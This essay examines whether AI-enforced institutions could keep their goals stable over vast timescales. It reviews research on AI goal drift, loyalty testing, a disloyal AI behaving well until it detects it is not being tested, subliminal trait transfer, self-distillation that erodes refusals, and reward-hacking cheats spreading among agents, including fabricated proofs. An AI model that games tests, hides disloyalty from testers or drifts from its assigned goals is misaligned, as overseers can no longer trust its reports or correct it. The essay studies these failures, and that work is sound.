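Error correction makes sure that a computer runs a program correctly, but a correctly running AI can still change its goals as it learns. An AI inspector would have to keep learning about new laboratories, new techniques and new ways of hiding them. If designers could store an AI's goals separately from the rest of its mind, they could protect the goals by copying that file. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't assume that this separation will be possible, since an AI's goals may be as scattered through its habits of thought as people's seem to be.

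Their main remedy is to give less power to systems that have learned a lot than to systems that have changed little. The authority could reset routine inspectors to a tested state as often as it chose. This would help with boredom as well as drift. American bomber crews stopped taking nuclear weapons seriously over a period of sixteen years. An inspector reset every morning would be as alert after ten thousand years as it was on its first day.

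Some jobs take too long for that. A researcher studying a new pathogen might need months of accumulated knowledge, so the authority would assign supervisors who spent much less time on the subject and had to approve every finding. The supervisors might not be able to tell whether each step was right, but they could veto anything that looked catastrophic. To counter random drift, the authority could give the same task to several systems with slightly different experience and act on the majority's answer. This works less well if the same lesson tends to change every system in the same way, which is the shared-fault problem.

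For its most important decisions, the authority would start many copies of the original mind and brief them in different ways. Some copies could help decide what the others should hear, and then all of them would discuss the case. Suppose ten copies receive the same evidence about a laboratory. Those that hear the owner's defence first approve the laboratory, while those that hear the accusation first do not. The authority would then know that the order of the briefing had determined the copies' answers, but not which answer was right.

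Testers could check an AI's loyalty by staging a crisis in which it had a chance to betray the authority. As long as they were at least as clever as the AI, they could anticipate how it might recognise a test. But a disloyal AI might behave well until it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore supervise the AI closely whenever it met something unprecedented, and look inside its mind for signs that it was trying to work out whether it was in a test. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that was transparent enough for this.

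Many of these methods would be monstrous if used on human beings. Testers could run thousands of copies of a mind, put some under extreme stress and then erase them all. If the machines can suffer, the authority might stay faithful to its purpose by continually doing something terrible to them. The three authors acknowledge this ethical problem and set it aside.

### Asking the founders

MacAskill gives a simpler version of much of this. A world power writes a constitution, aligns an AI that understands it and wants to enforce it, and gives that AI command of the country, or at least makes every military and police robot obey the constitution and defer to the AI when its meaning is unclear. Officials store the AI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it thinks, in several places. As the enforcing AIs learn, they periodically reload the original so that it can check whether the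 others have departed from their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds. Madison and Hamilton had written most of *The Federalist*, the classic defence of the constitution, but by 1791 they disagreed about whether the constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank. Madison said it did not. By 1816, when he was president, he had decided that years of practice had settled the question, and he signed a law creating one. A Madison reloaded from 1791 might have reported that the president had drifted, though someone who thought that constitutions should take account of experience would have said that he had learned from it.

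*AGI and Lock-in* gives three signs of drift: the newer version plainly contradicts the original values, the original would reject a fair summary of the newer version's reasoning, or the verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. The older Madison might well have failed the second test. That test would also become harder to apply over time, because a mind from the founding would have to learn a thousand years of history before it could understand the case, and by then it would not be quite the original.

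Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that when the originals cannot agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is imperfect but certainly not catastrophic. For a security singleton, this would usually mean banning the new technique. Each ban might be reasonable, but the list of bans would grow as long as people kept inventing things, and the authority's powers would grow with it. The FBI widened its mandate because its officers kept imagining new threats, and a perfectly loyal machine could do the same by following its founders' instruction to be careful.

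For complicated goals, the three authors lean towards a small group of central interpreters. Other machines would not need to understand the whole purpose. Supervisors would check only that these machines knew roughly what the interpreters would say and were motivated to follow it, which is easier to test. A subordinate that was unsure would ask the interpreters. But anyone who controlled the interpreters would control everything else, so the authority would need several of them and a procedure for settling their disagreements before anyone acted.

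MacAskill also describes a version without a world government. Two countries could agree on a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to obey it, as long as each could examine the other's AIs to confirm that they would. This resembles Deudney's plan for states to bind one another with no sovereign above them. It would answer part of Craig's objection, since the AIs inside each country would refuse to break the treaty. The arrangement depends on being able to read an AI's goals from its weights and on neither country having a second, hidden set of machines. The problem of inspection would therefore remain.

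### Rebellion without the guards' help

If no official or soldier can betray the authority, a rebellion has to defeat it by force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that no rebellion could do this. The authority could build far more loyal AIs than there are people, and a strike by workers would not hurt it because machines would also produce its energy and supplies. It could assign each person an AI that watches them all the time, at least as effectively as a loyal human would.

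At the 2022 price they quote, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching one person for a year would have cost about $88,000, roughly six times world output per person. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years, the slow rate would reduce the yearly cost to about $14,600, still about equal to world output per person, and the fast rate would reduce it to about $290, around twice the price of Bostrom's necklace. The three authors expect AGI to make computing cheaper and the world richer, so even this level of surveillance would use only a small part of the economy.

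They doubt that the authority would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons powerful enough to threaten it and from founding colonies beyond its reach. A security singleton would have to do most of this anyway. Such an authority might have less reason than past dictatorships to censor ideas, because it would lose no power even if the entire population came to hate it.

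Watching unaligned AI would be harder, because a loyal AI may not understand what a cleverer one is doing. The authority would have to keep the best AI for itself or ban any AI better than its own. The authors are most uncertain about hacking. The shared-fault calculation understates this risk because it only covers faults that the authority runs into by chance, whereas a hacker looks for them. A hacker who found a weakness in one inspector might be able to use it on all of them before the authority could respond.

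Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an authority nobody could overthrow might still let people change its policies by voting. This would be much better than a permanent dictatorship, but voters would rely entirely on the machines to uphold the constitution. In an ordinary democracy, by contrast, a president who ignores an election has to worry that the army won't go along. MacAskill describes an even bleaker possibility, in which rulers design most of the beings they govern to support them and so would win every vote, even if it was free and fair.

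### How much confidence the argument deserves

The three authors are more confident about some steps than others.

| Step or timescale | Confidence in *AGI and Lock-in* |
|---|---|
| Storing a detailed goal without errors | "Solid" |
| Aligning AI with that goal | Likely to be solvable, given enough time and investment |
| Preventing later drift | More likely than not |
| Resisting rebellion and natural disasters | "Solid" |
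| Millions of years on Earth | Especially confident that this is possible |
| A trillion years, if no aliens interfere | More likely than not to be possible, and at least plausible (20 per cent or more) |

They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. If one overlooked source had a 0.1 per cent chance of defeating the authority each century, it would almost certainly do so within a million years. Experiments lasting a few decades would be unlikely to reveal it.

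Their confidence also concerns whether an institution could be very stable rather than how often one would fail. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the alignment problem is solvable and a 60 per cent chance that drift is preventable. If the two are independent, there is a 45 per cent chance that a nearly indestructible authority is possible. If founders who could build one had a 20 per cent chance of doing it properly, the overall chance would be 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent assumed in the earlier calculation about unknown hazard rates. The inputs are my guesses, but nothing in the record of human institutions would support an overall chance anywhere near as high.

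### Karnofsky, Hanson and software that rots

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put forward a similar idea in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, which appeared before *AGI and Lock-in*. He imagines simulated people living in a virtual environment. Its owner could program it to return to an earlier state whenever somebody new came to power or a different religion became dominant. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, though he notes that the same method could permanently protect human rights. Someone outside could still hack or destroy the computer, unless it was light years away from anyone who wanted to do so.

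The economist Robin Hanson criticised the idea on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and he and Karnofsky had a short exchange in the comments. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky then named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important in history. He admitted that his treatment of it had been "pretty hand-wavy", but still thought technology could remove most of the reasons past rulers failed to keep things as they were. Besides the end of ageing and generational turnover, he expected governments to see and control far more of what went on, and bad weather and shortages to matter less. He also thought the desire for improvement might fade once there was little left to improve.

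Competition between societies, the point Hanson had stressed, was the exception. However tightly a government controls its own people, another government can attack it. Karnofsky replied that such competition might end if one country gained an overwhelming lead through AI, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space turned out to be easy to defend. If it continued, he thought the future might still be predictable, because competition would favour the most productive and aggressive beings until they populated most of the galaxy. He said he was far from confident about any of this.

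A singleton has no rivals while it lasts, so Hanson's point applies mainly to whether one would form and what would happen if part of it broke away. His later objections concern what goes wrong inside a singleton. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Cities, clubs and nations can last for ever, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last for ever, but it "consistently rots".

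In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how software rots. Programmers keep adding features and adapting a system to new machines and new customers. Parts that were separate come to depend on one another, so each change takes more work than the last, and eventually someone replaces the whole system with a new one. Legal systems also become more tangled, although a ruler occasionally tidies them up, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson asks whether a world government would rot in the same way, and whether keeping it very simple would prevent this.

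This kind of rot comes from changing the software. An unchanged program will give the same answers after a thousand years if it has a working machine to run on, though the questions may no longer matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would keep an untouched original for judging and use other systems for the work, which deals with part of Hanson's objection. But those other systems would include layers of supervisors, tests and specialised inspectors, which could become badly tangled as they adapted to one another over centuries. Restarting the original would not help much, because it would have no information about how the other systems had come to depend on one another. The authority could rewrite everything from scratch, as companies do, but it would then have to align a new system and switch over to it without a lapse.

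Hanson also doubts that an AI's values will be neatly separate from the rest of its mind. The two sides are closer on this than they seem, since most of the precautions in *AGI and Lock-in* are meant for the case where he is right. They disagree about whether resets and supervision would be enough. Nobody has run such an institution for even one year, so neither side has direct evidence.

Hanson had feared that a world government would rot, destroy civilization or forbid people to colonise space. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had missed the most worrying possibility, that it might be competent and have bad values. If he were persuaded that the engineering would work, he would have more reason to worry about this.

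### Stopping inquiry to stop drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution could protect its values by blocking learning that threatens them. If a certain argument regularly made loyal AIs change their minds, the institution could build a weak AI to recognise the argument and keep every other system from encountering it. It could also prevent anyone in the world from working on philosophy that might lead to the argument. Values that would be abandoned on reflection could then last indefinitely, because nobody would be allowed to reflect on them. The most extreme institution would also halt technological and social change, so that it never faced a case its founders had not considered.

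The three authors do not recommend this, and hope that few institutions would do it. They also consider the possibility that all minds willing to think hard about ethics would eventually reach similar conclusions. If so, only institutions that refused to think could keep a wide variety of values for ever. But stagnation is important to their case. They are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth because doing so is compatible with complete stagnation, so the version most likely to last is one that few people would want to live under.

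An authority that did no research might also be bad at its job. As Baruch recognised, inspectors need to understand the weapons they are looking for. An authority that had never studied nuclear physics would see nothing suspicious about a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Banning research for everyone would make discoveries of such weapons rarer, but someone could still make one by accident, as a person on Nielsen's magnesium planet might by striking the wrong kind of spark. The authority would then not know what had happened or how to stop the next person. It would also be unable to leave Earth, though the dangers of staying arise over much longer periods.

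A less drastic answer is to do the research in isolation. A group of AIs could look for black-ball technologies, report what they found to supervisors who had not followed all the reasoning, and then be reset. The authority would keep only the knowledge of which materials to look for. This might work quite well for chemistry and physics, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think purely technical progress is unlikely to change an AI's values. But supervisors who are told little enough to protect them from corruption may be unable to notice when the researchers are wrong.

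Other new questions concern what the authority is supposed to protect, and it could not hand those to a sealed laboratory. Suppose people begin to copy their minds onto computers, and after a few centuries most of the population is digital. Somebody then writes a program that could erase every digital mind at once. The founders told the authority to prevent mass killing, but they had only biological people in mind. Whether the program counts as a weapon depends on whether digital minds count as people. If the authority refused to consider that question because it feared where the answer might lead, it would leave the digital population unprotected.

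## Experiments on people with power and on AI agents

According to the engineering case, power may corrupt officials, while machines might hold a goal indefinitely. Researchers have tested both ideas on a small scale.

### Giving people power at random

An experiment that chooses leaders at random can show whether power itself corrupts people. Records of real rulers can't, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports such an experiment with 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader decided how to split money with followers, who sat anonymously in the same room and had no say. A leader could keep the default split, give up a little to help the followers, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had three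 followers instead of one, and some also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost the followers 180.

The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the selfish options.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The fourth option tripled the prize, so some of its effect may come from greater temptation rather than from power itself. Extra followers did not raise the prize, but they spread the loss, so each of three followers lost 20 points instead of 60. The rulers of a world authority could likewise spread the burden of their privileges over billions of people.

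In a second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent chose the selfish option. The 168 leaders then made five decisions in each of three stages. The experimenters gave 72 of them two more followers after the first stage and the fourth option after the second. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those given more. The chance that a leader with growing power would act selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 in the second and 39 in the third. For the other leaders it stayed at about 14 per cent. Most of the rise came in the last stage, when the prize also tripled.

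Founders may not be able to avoid this by appointing honest people. Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty started out less selfish, but found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of added power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. Careful selection may still help somewhat, because Bendahan and colleagues cite an earlier study by DeCelles and colleagues in which people with a weak moral identity were more self-interested when given power. In a later experiment, described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, researchers told 206 people that they had achieved the best leadership score and made half of them "boss" of a group task. The researchers concluded that power corrupts people by making them more narcissistic.

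The players were students playing for modest sums, an average of $59 for leaders in the second Swiss experiment. Nobody could catch or punish them, and Bendahan and colleagues point out that most real leaders have to consider that risk. The games therefore probably exaggerate how badly an ordinary official would behave. They may be a better guide to a world ruler whom no ally could threaten, because that ruler could not be punished either.

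Taking money is also different from abandoning a task, so the experiments are better evidence that a security singleton's rulers would exploit their subjects than that they would stop protecting them. But officials who will break their own rules for money might also take a bribe from a weapon-maker.

### Holding a goal through a long task

The corresponding worry for AI agents is goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions might tell an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while news reports and emails from stakeholders pressed it to pursue profit. Drift was scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible).

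All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a novel.

Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters pursuing the temporary goal. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. A security singleton could fail in a similar way after an emergency by leaving all its emergency powers in force, even if it adopted no new ones.

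Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which produced much less drift. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying patterns in their own record rather than losing track of distant instructions. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence only suggestive.

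Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure in models from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. They then gave these models the records of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and asked them to carry on. Many continued to drift. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the proper goal within ten quarters.

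This is a problem for the proposal to reset inspectors regularly. An inspector restored to its original state every morning would still have to read earlier case files. If those files recorded years of lax inspections, it might be lax too.

The result depended on the task. Menon and colleagues also had models order the queue in a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients could die while they waited, and administrators urged the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the goal, and nearly all returned to it after being given the record of an agent that was drifting from it. A perfect score meant favouring insured patients while others died. Agents like these would show the same kind of loyalty to an authority with a badly chosen purpose.

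The researchers also changed the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals, but a version of Sonnet that reasoned at length before acting usually did. A security singleton would need machines that ignored pressure from outsiders but accepted a lawful amendment, and a model that did one well could still fail at the other. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of current methods, finds no standard way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation.

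Tests of drift can also start too late. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which language models played people with values taken from an international survey. After the first two conversations, only 1.9 per cent (GPT-4o) to 6.4 per cent (Gemma-4-E4B) of the characters changed their values. But the models' final positions differed systematically from the survey profiles, and all the models moved towards values that emphasise survival. An authority that compared its machines only with how they behaved in their first week would miss any error already present by then. Using several models might not help if they all had the same bias.

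### Machines that train their successors

An authority might use its experienced inspectors to train new ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pick up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then have it continue thousands of lists of numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers and train a "student" on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's. In one setup, the chance that a student's answer mentioned wolves rose from 9 to 50 per cent.

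A human supervisor who read the training data would see only numbers. If an AI inspector came to favour a company or faction, it might pass on that preference through ordinary reports.

However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained the student's whole network instead of a small add-on, and usually weakened when the student's instructions differed from those used in training. It is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same original model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that traits can pass between different models if the training questions are varied enough. In an authority that ran identical copies of one mind, teacher and student would share the same original model.

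A possible defence is to filter the data more carefully. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that a few tokens carry most of the trait, at points where teachers with different traits would write different things, and that hiding those tokens from the student mostly prevents the transfer. The authority could compare a veteran inspector's output with what its stored original would have written, and remove the differences. But this might also remove useful lessons the veteran had learned.

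Students do not inherit their teachers' traits exactly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that preferred emerald could strengthen a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75 per cent of their 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. They did not study chains of students, but small errors of this kind could add up over many generations.

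Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a chain in which each updated model teaches the next. In each round, a model writes or assesses an answer with a hint, then learns to behave the same way without it. The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely, and the hint was the word "Excellent". On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26 to 94 per cent and Qwen3's from 31 to 97 per cent. When a simulated user praised the early refusals, Qwen3's rate still rose to as much as 64 per cent.

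The models remained as good at mathematics as before, so a check of their general ability would have missed the change. Repeating the safety test would have caught it, but only because the researchers knew what to test for. The figures come from the point in training where the models behaved worst. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but training on specially selected ones did, so supervisors could not prevent it just by removing everything that looked dangerous. An authority could avoid such chains by training every new inspector from the stored original, but it would then have to teach each one from the beginning.

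### How cheating spreads

Agents also influence one another without retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session with one of six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the methods and predictions in advance. Agents received programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The rules forbade code designed to fool the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

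Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

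Vaid gives two explanations. Agents may treat the mark of acceptance as permission, and the record also shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. The second explanation would explain why agents copy rejected cheats. If it applies to inspectors, an authority that caught one taking a shortcut would have to keep the details from the others, but this secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to discover the authority's own failures.

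Vaid then planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating reached only 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. In a separate experiment with small teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat, but 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82 per cent of agents still cheating.

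In most of these experiments, Vaid supplied the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which the agents found one themselves. An agent working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could redefine symbols to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The system automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

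Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But founders could not rely on one test to pick the best model. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Resets looked more promising here than in the investment fund. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, so the notes evidently passed on much less of the habit than the full conversation did. An authority might therefore do better to give each new inspector a short summary instead of the complete file, provided the summary included everything the inspector needed.

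### Majority votes when errors spread

Contagion especially damages majority voting, which protects an authority from individual errors only if those errors are largely independent. Suppose seven inspectors examine the same laboratory and each has a 4 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the majority will wrongly approve it about once in 12,000 cases.

Now suppose the inspectors rule one after another and can read the earlier rulings. As in Vaid's teams, each has a 4 per cent chance of error after seeing only correct rulings, but a 94 per cent chance after seeing a wrong one. If any of the first four makes a mistake, most of those who follow will probably copy it. Overall, the majority will be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as a single inspector working alone.

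The 94 per cent is only an illustration, because Vaid's agents were writing programs, not judging laboratories. A fairly simple remedy is for each inspector to record its ruling before it sees any of the others. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that copies of the founding mind could discuss difficult cases, and they could still do so after a secret vote. Discussion would also let an honest inspector warn the rest. But a secret vote prevents only errors that pass from one inspector to another, not a false belief that all seven have held since their creation.

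### From short tests to long service

None of these experiments used a system built to stay the same for centuries. The companies that made the models wanted useful assistants, and most of the experiments tested whether a model would follow written instructions rather than whether it had a lasting goal of its own. Founders with decades to prepare could probably build a much more stable system. Models drifted less from their goals in the 2026 tests than in the 2025 tests on the same simulated fund, which is some evidence for this.

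Good results are equally hard to extrapolate. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test 84 times out of 84, its true failure rate in that situation could plausibly be as high as 3.5 per cent. In the earlier million-year example, inspectors could miss no more than about one weapon-maker in 140,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that inspectors were that reliable, testers would need about 420,000 trials without a failure.

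That is about 20 times the number of agents in Vaid's experiments, which is feasible with machines and practically impossible with human officials. Making the trials realistic is difficult. The longest runs by Arike and colleagues covered about 18 simulated years, but the agent faced much the same choice between two kinds of shares every quarter. Tests like these can show whether an agent grows careless when it repeats a task, but nobody can yet write a test of how it would judge a technology that hasn't been invented.

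## Evolution, distance and disasters over millions of years

An authority meant to last for millions of years would have to survive causes of failure that are too slow or too rare to have ended any state in history. One such cause is selection among the people, businesses and machines it governs.

### Selection inside the domain

Obeying security rules costs money, so a laboratory that evades inspections can grow slightly faster than its competitors. If evaders start with a billionth of an industry and grow 1 per cent faster per year than everyone else, they will control half of it after about 2,100 years. With an advantage of only 0.1 per cent, they will need about 21,000 years, which is still a small fraction of a million years.

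The authority could roughly cancel a 1 per cent advantage held by evading laboratories by closing 1 per cent of them each year. But it could never stop doing this, and the surviving evaders would increasingly be those best at hiding.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) applies similar reasoning to minds. People who had uploaded themselves to computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double in days. Those who wanted to compete might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, starting with arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Anyone who preferred to do these things personally would be less competitive. The economy might end up rich and complex but contain no conscious beings. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work. Bostrom doesn't predict either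 outcome, but he sees no good reason to assume that evolution will avoid them. A security singleton could prevent every bombing and still not prevent the loss of all conscious beings in the first outcome.

Bostrom considers two remedies. One is to stop such competitors from arising. Careful copying can eliminate random mutations, but people also change as they learn, and combinations of modules may behave in ways that nobody foresaw. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to multiply faster. The other remedy is to change what succeeds, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could do this for long, because it has no competitors. A single country that sacrificed output for leisure would fall behind countries that did not, so selection would resume among countries.

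This would greatly widen a security singleton's narrow mandate, since it would need to tax whole ways of life and perhaps limit reproduction. But it might need such powers for its own safety. If an authority is 1,000 times as strong as its subjects but its resources grow one percentage point more slowly than theirs each year, its subjects will match it after about 700 years. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it implausible that a new technology could favour some set of values strongly enough for a weak faction to overpower a dominant authority that has unlimited loyal machines. That seems right as long as the authority's resources keep pace with its subjects', which it could ensure with a tax that rises with the economy.

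### Three ways to stop competition

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the general danger an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

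A world government could prevent this kind of outcome by banning practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, with no outside power enforcing the rules. The remaining possibility is a strong defensive advantage, which would let people ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans were safe from farmers until ships could reach them.

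If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who puts each of these at 50 per cent should therefore give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5 per cent chance. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, and argues only that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence in at least one of the three conditions. That condition also has to last. A world government that dissolved after a million years would have ruled for about a thousandth of the time Earth has left to support life.

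The two alternatives to a world government, coordination between states and a defensive advantage, both look inadequate against black-ball technologies. Coordination between states that distrust each other depends on verification, which is easy to sabotage. In a 2015 programming contest described by Assadi, entrants had to write innocent-looking software for checking that a country was dismantling real warheads. The winning program secretly let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. A defensive advantage that keeps out armies might do nothing against a pathogen.

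Assadi also suggests that modern technology changes too quickly for selection to run to completion, because the most successful practice at one level of technology may be useless at the next. This is a problem for an authority that halts invention to make itself more stable, because selection would then have thousands of years to act under the same conditions. To avoid this, the authority might have to prevent social change as well. Bostrom thinks a completely static society might stop dangerous variants from arising, but he considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

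### Selection among the authority's own departments

A singleton has no outside competitors, but its departments compete with one another for money and staff. Suppose there are ten equal inspectorates, and one reports slightly more threats than the others, perhaps because its managers are sincerely more anxious. If its budget grows 1 per cent per year faster than the others' budgets as a result, it will have half of the total budget after about 220 years and 90 per cent after about 440. This can happen without anyone lying or planning a takeover, as long as the inspectorate trains its recruits in its own habits and the government gives more money to inspectorates that report more threats.

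The same process could favour laziness if the government rewarded low costs and few complaints. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson expects internal conflict and the pursuit of political favours to grow as outside competition weakens. He also points out that innovation falls sharply in industries dominated by a few firms. His *Dangers of Competent Governance* notes that governments often use smaller-scale competition within their own organisations. A security singleton could do this by hiding harmless imitation weapons and giving larger budgets to the departments that found them. This would apply Bostrom's second remedy to the authority itself. However, departments might become very good at finding imitations without getting better at finding real weapons.

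Selection would affect departments run by machines less, because error correction can prevent random changes to the machines' stored goals. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that machines with different experiences would still vary, and that something like a computer virus could conceivably arise without anyone writing it. It expects frequent resets and tests to catch any fault that copied itself. But resets would not stop a habit that spread through shared records, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

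### The race for unclaimed stars

Competition would be hardest to control at the edge of settled space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists who land at a star, build up resources and send out more ships. He assumes that colonists have varied values, colonies act independently, nobody can enforce a claim to a star before someone arrives there, and the first to arrive keeps it.

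The colonists at the very front must then be those who advance fastest on average. In Hanson's model they maximise

x/T, subject to R/(C × A) ≥ 1,

where x is the distance to the next colony and T is the time between one landing and the next. R is the amount a colony can spend on ships when it launches them, C is the cost of each ship, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. The condition says that each colony must found at least one more on average, or the line dies out. If colonies at the front were founding more than one, some could launch earlier with fewer ships and pull ahead. At the front, therefore, each colony founds only one successor on average, and its people can afford nothing that would slow them down.

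For example, suppose stars are ten light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 100 years. Settlers who spend 100 years at each star will advance 5,000 light years in 100,000 years. Those who spend only 50 will advance about 6,700, and can be the first to claim everything beyond the slower group.

A singleton could prevent the race by controlling who leaves, but it would have to act early, because an authority on Earth would struggle to catch independent ships once they were travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the behaviour of our descendants on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

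Selection also needs many generations, and settlement might take only a few. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which involves few generations because a civilization sends probes directly to very distant destinations. MacAskill's essay on path-dependence for Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy. If so, a singleton could launch every probe itself, with the same goals in each. Hanson's race would then have little chance to develop, though the colonies could still change after the probes arrived.

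### Why distant colonies need rules in advance

The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away. A colony there would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question. If the colony rebelled, Earth would find out about four years later, and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to arrive. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so hearing of a rebellion on the opposite side and sending ships there would take about 1.1 million years.

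Even the shortest of these delays is far too long for a security singleton. The most dangerous technologies Bostrom describes might be misused within hours or days of their discovery, so local inspectors would need the authority and the means to stop that misuse without waiting for orders from Earth.

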